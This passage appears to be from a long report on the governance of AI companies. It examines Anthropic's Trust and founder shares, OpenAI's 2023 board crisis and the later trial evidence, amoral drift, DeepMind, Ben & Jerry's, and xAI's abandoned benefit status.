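Employees are in some ways good judges of a dispute between trustees and founders. They know the models better than any trustee, and many joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. They also have some power over the company even without a vote, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave. A formal vote at least lets the trustees put their case and count their supporters before anyone resigns.

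Staff are not disinterested, however, because managers hire, promote and pay them, and many of them own shares. Those shares give them a much stronger financial reason to protect a successful chief executive than to oppose the delay of a single model. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion. If a six-month delay cost the company $2 billion, the employee would lose less than $7,000. If the dispute led to the chief executive's departure and the share price fell by 20%, the employee would lose $1 million.

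The trustees would also have to campaign among people who work for the founders opposing them. The trustees meet part-time, while the founders speak to the staff every week. If the safety problem were confidential, or if describing it might help criminals, the trustees could not explain it fully to thousands of voters. The founders could appeal to those voters to keep the company together without explaining the problem.

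The vote could still help the trustees. Founders who expected to lose would probably let the removal go through, because losing publicly to their own staff would be embarrassing. The vote therefore gives the founders a reason to keep the staff's trust on safety, which neither an ordinary charter nor a founder's ten-vote shares would do.

### The founders cannot agree

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it votes its share. Any four of the seven founders therefore control 50.1% of the general vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, though those four would own only about 5% of the company.

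If no majority forms, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes supported a proposal that Anthropic publish its safety test results, 60% of the Class F share's votes would support it too.

| Position of the founders | Class F votes in favour | Class A votes in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more oppose it | 0% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
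| No majority | 30.1% | 29.9% | 60% |
| Four or more support it | 50.1% | 29.9% | 80% |

The proposal would fail if the founders united against it, even with every Class A vote in favor, because Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the votes. If the founders deadlocked, Class A holders would decide the outcome, including the founders themselves, who own a small minority of those shares.

Seven founders are unlikely to deadlock, because they cannot tie if they all vote yes or no. A tie would require an abstention or an election with several candidates. If the founders split three to three and the seventh abstained, the public would decide. Three founders who knew that shareholders agreed with them would therefore need only to persuade one colleague to abstain. If one founder left, the remaining six could tie without anyone abstaining.

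Public shareholders thus have a small and unpredictable chance to influence the company, and only when its leaders are badly divided. Even in a deadlock, Class A holders could fill at most the three seats that the founders normally control, and none of the Trust's seats.

### Fewer than three founders remain

Founders can leave Founder LLC one at a time without weakening its vote. When three are left, two form a majority, so two people could control 50.1% of the general vote. Once fewer than three have remained for 90 days, the Class F share disappears.

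Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose, but they could not replace all three quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. On a board of seven, two or three seats would come up each year, and some would belong to the Trust. Anthropic would adopt this staggered board as its shareholders gained some real votes. Staggered boards are usually meant to slow down a hostile buyer, who would have to win elections over several years. Most large American companies have given them up because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

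The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful group in the company. 凤凰网 reports that the Trust would then last until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares voted to end it, or until it chose to withdraw and the board approved. Holders of a little over 15% could therefore block a shareholder vote to end it. If the threshold is a percentage of all ordinary shares rather than of votes cast, shareholders who don't vote would also help keep the Trust in place.

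Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission comes to hold Class T, or that Class T ceases to exist. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But these provisions impose only the weak duties of a PBC, so they would do little to protect the mission if nobody who cared about it elected the board.

All this may be a long way off. The founders may give up their control ten years after the listing, but nothing forces them to. Dina reports that they can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If successors count towards the minimum of three, founder control could outlast the founders, and shareholders would not know in advance who would inherit it.

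### Was the Trust ever powerless?

The May 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the most pointed early criticism of the Trust. Anthropic cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit, but had not published the details. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

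There is now much less reason to worry about stockholders. The trustees have put four people on the board, two of whom now make up its safety committee. Outside investors cannot win a general vote while the founders hold Class F shares and can agree, and an 85% majority is very hard to reach in a listed company. A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to cut its safety spending would have to persuade either the founders or the trustees.

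The founders and their staff are now the bigger obstacle. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. That is how a serious dispute would end, although "overrule" slightly overstates their legal power. The founders and staff together can deny the trustees a fourth reliable director, but they cannot remove the other three, who would still attend every meeting, read the papers and vote. By dissenting, those three can make a reckless decision awkward and well documented. An ordinary founder-controlled company has no equivalent way to guarantee that.

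Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, reaches a similar view by considering the trustees' powers. He told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors, and that if they disagree with the directors, they "may not be able to remove a majority".

The other half of the early complaint, about secrecy, still applied in October 2026. loops wrote that month that neither the agreement governing the Trust nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could in principle oblige the trustees to use their share in certain ways. loops hoped Anthropic would publish both as part of the listing, but argued that it should not wait until then.

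The trustees are also still not publicly known to have opposed the company, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has twice asked for a delay. The Trust would matter most if the founders stopped sharing its mission, and nobody can judge from its record so far how it would perform then.

### Good governance or AI safety?

Mowshowitz also observes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership supports this. Of the original five trustees, only Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026.

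- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

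The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, had joined and left in the meantime. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, and described AI as a matter of competition between nations.

Christiano had made a career in AI safety research, but none of the four trustees has, and neither have any of the directors they and their predecessors chose. Yet AI safety is the first kind of expertise Anthropic listed in describing the trustees, both in 2023 and in the prospectus.

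This weakness is real but easy to exaggerate, because trustees mostly choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank or a large charity may be better at that than a machine-learning researcher. Narasimhan has spent years at a company that must prove its products safe before selling them. A former finance chief can tell when managers present figures selectively. These people should be good at noticing when a board is getting poor information or when one executive has too much influence.

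The trustees are less able to notice that a test for dangerous capabilities is badly designed. In a dispute over the unfinished model, the managers would present technical evidence, and the trustees would need someone independent to tell them whether it was sound. A trustee or director with that knowledge would help, as would a small technical staff that did not report to Anthropic's managers. Both the Trust and the board had empty seats in October, which gave the trustees an easy chance to add such a trustee or director.

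OpenAI's Foundation looks more like a safety body because its committee can halt a release and now includes Christiano, but Anthropic's trustees have fewer conflicts of interest. A company could combine these strengths, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so.

### What public shareholders give up

Investors who don't care about the mission have complaints too. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Two groups hold the power instead, and neither depends much on public stockholders' votes.

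Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) about a similar problem at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. The board later set off a political dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Fried said the board members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, "and they couldn't easily be removed".

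Anthropic's trustees are also hard to remove, but they can do much less damage on their own. Their three secure directors cannot outvote the other four, and the committee and the staff can stop them from getting a fourth. Each limit addresses Fried's worry but also strengthens the charge that the Trust is weak. A company cannot both give its overseers enough power to stop the founders and promise investors that the overseers will never do anything costly, and Anthropic has mostly resolved this conflict in the founders' favour.

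Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but it exempts controlled companies, and the Trust's majority makes Anthropic one. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The Trust's formal control thus allowed a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust's choice of the designated director.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries more about how to measure success. Benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit, especially for people in Silicon Valley who believe that whatever they are building is good for the world. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Shareholders who lose money because of a precaution will want to know what it achieved, but neither the founders nor the trustees are required to show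 them.

Public shareholders do gain information. Gadinis expects that information to be perhaps as powerful as the formal structure, because a listed company must answer questions that a private one can ignore. The prospectus already supports this, since the general public learned about the designated director, the employees' vote and the rules for a founders' deadlock only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

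In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in the week of the flotation who can say no when the company's mission conflicts with its financial interests. Investors cannot, unless the founders are deadlocked. The founders can if the designated director or one of the Trust's other directors agrees with them. The trustees can if all four of their directors agree.

### An experiment with new rules

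Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the seven of them are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but it depends on their characters, and the company created the Trust so that the mission would not depend wholly on anyone's character. Anthropic defends the Trust itself on the grounds that the trustees are independent, because the arrangements minimise their exposure to the company's financial performance. It says the provisions for the distant future "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company declined to comment when Reuters asked about the plan in October.

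The best reply to the Trust's critics dates from 2023, when the lawyers who described the Trust for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance wrote that Anthropic was "an empirically oriented company" and saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". If the Trust is an experiment, it is unsurprising that the first version was imperfect or that the company has revised it.

In the three years of this experiment, investors accepted the Trust when the company listed. Well-known people agreed to serve as trustees, though several did not stay long. The trustees were slow to fill an important seat. Nothing has yet tested whether they would resist the founders, and the 2026 rules make it harder for them to win if they try.

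Anthropic made the revisions, probably with the trustees' agreement, but not in response to any published finding that the old rules had failed. The founders gained a majority of the general vote, the staff gained a vote on one director, and the trustees gained little. Calling the Trust an experiment would be more convincing if Anthropic stated in advance what would lead it to give the trustees more power, as well as less.

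## When investors, suppliers and staff outweigh legal control

Anthropic's trustees have never had to test their power in a fight with the company's management. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had such a fight in November 2023. They used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but gave way within days to people who had no vote on the board. Those people had informal power, the influence that comes from supplying money, computing capacity or work that a company cannot do without.

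### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board then had six members. Three were insiders: Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who owned no OpenAI equity, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four directors could dismiss Altman without investors' approval.

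On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document ending Altman's employment (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day. The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he soon quit the company.

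Microsoft at first promised to keep working with the new leadership. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) added that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need". The directors spent the weekend discussing Altman's possible return, but on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

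On Monday the staff sent the board a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed in full. They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations. They said they might move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever was one of them. Venture investors were looking for legal ways to force the board to change its mind.

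The employees had money at stake too. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The previous sale had valued it at $29 billion. Leaving aside new share issues, an employee with a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price could have expected to sell it for nearly $3 million.

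Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Altman and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, described the settlement in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor became chair of a three-person board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got an observer without a vote. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman did not regain his seat until the following March. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track.

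### What the 2026 trial revealed

Much of what happened in private came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI.

The directors had written evidence. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page report that, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* confirms that he sent it only to the independent directors. Some of its material came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati did not tell her staff that she had supplied material for the report, and she was the first to sign their letter.

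Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she feared the company would collapse without him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. She also thought the board had not followed a trustworthy process.

Because the board explained so little, other people guessed at its reasons. On the Sunday, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss"; the email was published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he never got clear answers from the directors and that he suspected "jealousies".

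Text messages also showed that Microsoft was closely involved in choosing the next board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a conversation on the Tuesday between Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Altman proposed the three directors who took over that night. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial", and Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept him.

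Nadella testified that Altman had started this discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Both statements may be true. Microsoft supplied the money and the computers, so it had little need to make demands, and Altman had good reason to ask what Microsoft would accept because he was negotiating his own return.

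The old board briefly looked for another partner. Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic had expressed "excitement" about a possible merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Practical obstacles ended the talks quickly. Sutskever recalled that other directors had favoured the idea, but Toner publicly disputed this, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

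### Why did the board lose?

Weiss notes that people often cite the episode as proof that pressure from investors and staff can make legal control almost meaningless. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley told the court she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". Yet the directors reversed the decision within a week, and three of the four who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats.

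OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal was therefore not a direct test of whether overseers can stop a dangerous product.

That distinction is smaller than it sounds, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot check safety either. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She was used to the board knowing little, so she was not surprised. Managers' control of information is also an informal power, and it had weakened OpenAI's board long before anyone threatened to resign.

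Another view is that the structure worked and the directors used it badly. No court overturned the dismissal, and Altman could return only because the directors agreed. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion but had rushed, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer the board's concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, later criticised the rushed process, the board's inexperience and its poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

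A better-prepared board would have found a successor willing to defend the decision in public, and shown staff at least part of the evidence on the first day. That might have prevented a revolt by 97% of the workforce. But anyone the directors consulted while preparing could have warned Altman, giving him time to rally the same supporters.

Uber's history casts doubt on the more pessimistic view that any board, whatever its charter, would have lost to employees who could all move to a rich partner within days. In 2017 several large investors pressed Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, to resign as chief executive. He stayed out even though he and his allies controlled most of the votes and more than a thousand employees signed a petition for his return. The investors wanted him gone, and no other company was offering to hire the whole staff.

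At OpenAI, investors and staff both opposed the dismissal. An ordinary startup's board would probably have included investors, who would either have argued against the dismissal or helped carry it out. OpenAI's directors did not answer to investors, so they could act without consulting them, but they then lacked investors' support in dealing with the consequences. The directors' poor explanation probably made the revolt larger and faster, but it is much less clear that a good one would have saved them once Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

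### Why a sincere overseer may give way

Weiss uses a numerical example to show that overseers can yield to pressure without being weak, corrupt or badly prepared. A startup has one product, and an overseer who wants only the best result for society controls the company. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 more to society but somewhat less profitable. The startup's only investor cares only about profit and threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the investor withdraws, the company closes and the value to society is 0.

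| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the overseer does if left alone | What the overseer does under the threat | Society's loss from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Lets the company close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

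At −15 the product is harmful even with the feature, so the threat makes no difference. At −5 the product is harmful without the feature, so the overseer refuses to release it, and society loses the safe version it could have had. At 5 the product does some good even without the feature, and the overseer is right to release it because the alternative is no product at all. The threat does the most damage in this last case.

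Weiss concludes that only "fundamentalists", who would put reducing risk above everything else, could resist every threat of this kind. But they would make bad overseers, since they would also reject products whose benefits far exceeded their dangers.

The example leaves out the investor's own losses. Someone who has put $100 million into the startup would lose it if the company closed, so the threat may be a bluff. An overseer with no discretion could more easily resist the threat. If the charter barred any release without the feature, the investor would know that threats were useless and might prefer a slightly less profitable product to none. But if the investor really was ready to leave, the company would close and society would lose a product worth 5.

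OpenAI's directors were in a worse position than Weiss's overseer. According to the staff letter, they told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The overseer reasons the same way about a product worth −5 to society, but refusing helps only if it stops the product. OpenAI's researchers would have carried on at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. If they had released the same product there, society would have ended up with −5 instead of 0, and the directors would have lost their influence over what came next.

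Some of the people who signed the letter reasoned this way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to prioritize safety. Sutskever called his reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate attempt to save OpenAI from destruction.

### Amoral drift and the employees who own shares

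A company can also lose its mission slowly, without a crisis. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift" and explain how it can happen even if no one is especially greedy.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to save money by dumping waste in a river. A shareholder with 100 shares would make $1,000 by accepting, but might happily give that up to keep the river clean. However, the company has 100 million shares, so their refusal would almost certainly change nothing, and they sell. If most shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and dump the waste themselves. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

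The defences Hart and Zingales suggest all take power from ordinary shareholders. They include special charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders in this way but may have been "solving for the wrong variable". They then gave shares or claims on profits to employees and technology suppliers, whose cooperation they needed every day. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

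Paying employees in shares can lead them to support risks they would otherwise oppose. If a gamble is equally likely to triple the company's value or bankrupt it, an employee who earns only a salary should oppose it, because they could lose their job and would gain little from success. An employee with $1 million in shares would end up with either $3 million or nothing, an average of $1.5 million, so they have good reason to support the gamble if they can easily find another job. Similarly, a supplier that the company pays in cash prefers a stable customer, but one with a large stake in the company may prefer the gamble.

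A company's engineers and the owner of its data centres can stop it from working, which ordinary shareholders cannot do by voting or selling their shares. The chapter quotes Altman as telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to Microsoft's servers.

This is a plausible but incomplete account of November 2023, and the chapter acknowledges that it is speculative. The risk of losing the share sale gave nearly all the staff a reason to want Altman back, but Campbell's testimony shows that at least one of them had a different reason. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though he also owned a stake, which WIRED reports was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

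Microsoft's influence over OpenAI appears to have grown gradually, both before and after the crisis. In 2022 Nadella wrote that it made "no sense" for Microsoft to spend so much on OpenAI without control of its destiny. Over three rounds of investment, Microsoft turned its informal power into contractual rights: a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company, and a part in "major decisions" that affected commercial use. Early in 2023 Nadella told Altman that "sooner is best" for charging ChatGPT users. Microsoft had no seat on the board throughout this period.

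OpenAI also closed two of its safety teams in 2024. It disbanded the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May. Campbell learned at the end of the year that the company would dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more in products.

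The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has since asked twice for a model to be delayed, so the drift has not all been towards profit. The chapter explains well why the pressure towards profit continues even when shareholders have almost no votes. Nobody has measured how much of that pressure comes from staff and suppliers and how much from competition, which would push a company towards profit even if none of its employees held shares.

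### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never said publicly who sat on it. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to negotiate independence through a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's. They thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

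The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's managers had told their staff. A council made up mostly of Google executives would reportedly review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. The company lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent cancelled £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Google supplied DeepMind's computers and was by far its largest customer. The founders could have resigned, but a new laboratory would have needed money and computers from another large technology company. OpenAI's staff could threaten their board with resignation in 2023 because Microsoft had already offered to provide both.

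A smaller promise of independence at DeepMind had lapsed before. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work with British hospitals, and the panel published critical reports. Google took over that work in 2018, and the panel ended. DeepMind had created it voluntarily, so its members had no right to continue.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined laboratory. Hassabis probably has more influence over Google's AI now than he would if DeepMind were independent. But that influence is informal and lasts only as long as Google's leaders want him there.

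### Ben & Jerry's and its two owners

Unlike DeepMind, Ben & Jerry's had a signed agreement. Unilever's purchase contract of 2000 gave the brand's independent board primary responsibility for its social mission. Most of the directors chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

The arrangement lasted for two decades, mainly because the mission rarely cost Unilever much. Then, in 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever bypassed the decision the following year by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which continued to sell the ice cream there. The board sued. A federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled.

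The Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever were soon in court again. In 2024 the board accused Unilever of stopping it from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza, and in 2025 it alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive for supporting its activism, without the consultation that the contract required. Unilever then separated its ice cream business into a new listed firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Within weeks Magnum announced a nine-year limit on service on the Ben & Jerry's board, which the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors had already exceeded. Magnum presented the rule as good governance, while Mittal's supporters saw it as a way to silence the board.

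Although the directors were hard to remove, the owners could easily bypass them. Unilever owned the business, so it could sell part of it, and the new owner found a rule that Unilever had not tried.

Still, the contract let the directors sue, make the dispute public and force Unilever to negotiate, none of which DeepMind's founders could do. An AI company's overseers could improve on such a contract by controlling the assets that matter, for example through a veto over any sale or licence of the company's models. Without that veto, managers who could not release a model themselves might license it to a partner that would.

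### Can a company narrow the gap?

A supplier has less leverage over a company that can also buy computing from others. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and that OpenAI can now offer its products on any company's cloud. If the events of 2023 happened again, Microsoft could do less damage by withdrawing.

Suppliers still have their own interests when a company has more of them. The seven chip and computing companies that bought shares in Anthropic would all like it to grow quickly and buy more from them. Large orders also put pressure on the buyer. OpenAI will have trouble paying for the cloud services it has agreed to buy from Microsoft unless it keeps selling new products.

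Cash reserves address the investor's threat in Weiss's example. Suppose the startup has a chance *q* of surviving without its investor. If the product is worth 5 without the safety feature and 15 with it, giving way is worth 5 and refusing is worth 15*q* on average, so the overseer should refuse if *q* is more than one third. If the feature still adds 10 but the product is worth *V* without it, the overseer should refuse if *q* > *V* / (*V* + 10). For a product worth 40, *q* must be more than 80%. The more good a product would do without the safety feature, the more secure the company's money has to be before a sincere overseer will risk losing the product to insist on the feature.

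Reserves run out quickly at a leading AI developer. A company that spent $4 billion a month more than it earned would need $24 billion to get through a six-month delay without new funding. Europe's foundation-owned companies, which have little debt, give some support for relying on reserves, but most of them never needed outside money on this scale. Anthropic raised far more than $24 billion when it listed, but it has not yet had to use that money to resist an investor.

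Changing how staff are paid is harder. The Harvard Law Review chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted might set easy targets, so the chapter favors giving the job to an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust. Some dangers could also take decades to appear, while most employees expect their shares within a few years.

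Paying more in cash would avoid these problems, but startups rarely have enough. The chapter discusses two unusual kinds of debt that could raise it. The company would not have to repay the first if it met its social goals. The second would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting existing shareholders. In both cases, existing owners would lose money if the company drifted from its mission. However, lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of the mission are hard to find, and a private company cannot appeal to the general public for them.

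Cash pay could even make a walkout easier, because employees would not have to give up unvested shares when they resigned. During the 2023 crisis, the head of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Less share-based pay would give staff less reason to defend a chief executive whose leadership is profitable, but it would not stop them from leaving if they thought the board was incompetent.

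Better preparation costs much less than any of these measures. After its review, OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on its mission, which should help directors hear about problems from someone other than the chief executive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had its candidates ready when it replaced most of the drug maker's board, though it also had the support of most other shareholders. No AI company's overseers have yet made a refusal last when their main investors, suppliers and staff all opposed it.

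## Changing or abandoning a structure, and who can object

Overseers who win an argument with investors can still lose their powers later if the company's rules are easy to rewrite. How long a novel structure lasts depends on who must approve changes to it and whether anyone outside the company can sue to block them.

### How each legal form can be undone

At a Delaware corporation, the board proposes a charter amendment and shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it. A class of shares normally votes separately if the amendment would affect its special rights. Shareholders cannot propose an amendment themselves, so whoever chooses the directors has some say over every amendment.

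A PBC can return to ordinary status in the same way. Delaware used to require two thirds of the shares to approve the change, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. The company does not have to show that it has achieved its public benefit or that doing so has become impossible. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote might be enough for shareholder approval. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the Trust elects most of the board.

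A merger can have the same effect as an amendment because the old charter may not survive it, so careful drafters restrict both. The terms that the California Attorney General agreed with OpenAI require the Foundation's approval for changes that damage its special rights, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". An LLC's owners can change their agreement as the agreement allows. Stockholders now need an 85% vote to end Anthropic's Trust.

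A charity has much less freedom. Its directors can amend its charter, but they must still use the assets it already holds for the purpose donors gave them for. If a charity raised $10 million for a children's hospital, its directors could not spend it on a museum instead, even if they thought a museum would do more good. They could sell the hospital's land, but only for a fair price, and would have to spend the proceeds on the original purpose.

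Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court held that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The signers read the decision to mean that a deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest approved it. The business judgment rule gives directors of an ordinary company far more discretion.

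### xAI gives up its benefit status

xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended the status. It needed nobody's consent outside the company.

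xAI did not announce that it had dropped its benefit corporation status. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in November 2024, when it joined Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, and again in May 2025. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology made the change public on 25 August 2025, about fifteen months after the amendment.

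Charter amendments are public filings, but people writing about xAI kept describing it as having benefit status after it had changed its charter. Fortune (2025) listed it among the AI companies with that status in May 2025. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal guide written when OpenAI's own conversion plans were already news, presented xAI as typical of AI startups that put social impact alongside profit.

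The public lost little of practical value apart from the annual report. The episode mainly shows that such a label is of little use to outsiders when a company can drop it without telling them. A legal duty to announce the change would burden companies very little and would at least let customers and recruits react.

### OpenAI's first plan

OpenAI could not change its structure as quietly, because a charity was at the top of it. Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a new PBC would run the business and would no longer sit under the nonprofit. The nonprofit would receive shares for its existing interest and hire its own staff for charitable work in "health care, education, and science".

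Two state attorneys general could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had jurisdiction because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California had it because the nonprofit held charitable assets in his state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, after the first news of a conversion. The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta had asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

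Much of the early argument was about how much the nonprofit should receive. Press reports that month put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. In February, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. Musk owned a competitor and may not have expected the board to accept, but the bid made it awkward for the nonprofit to accept a stake worth less than a third as much.

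The bid also gave OpenAI's managers their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover.

### The case against the plan

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month the Not For Private Gain letter went to both attorneys general. Its signers included ten former OpenAI employees and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who had described amoral drift.

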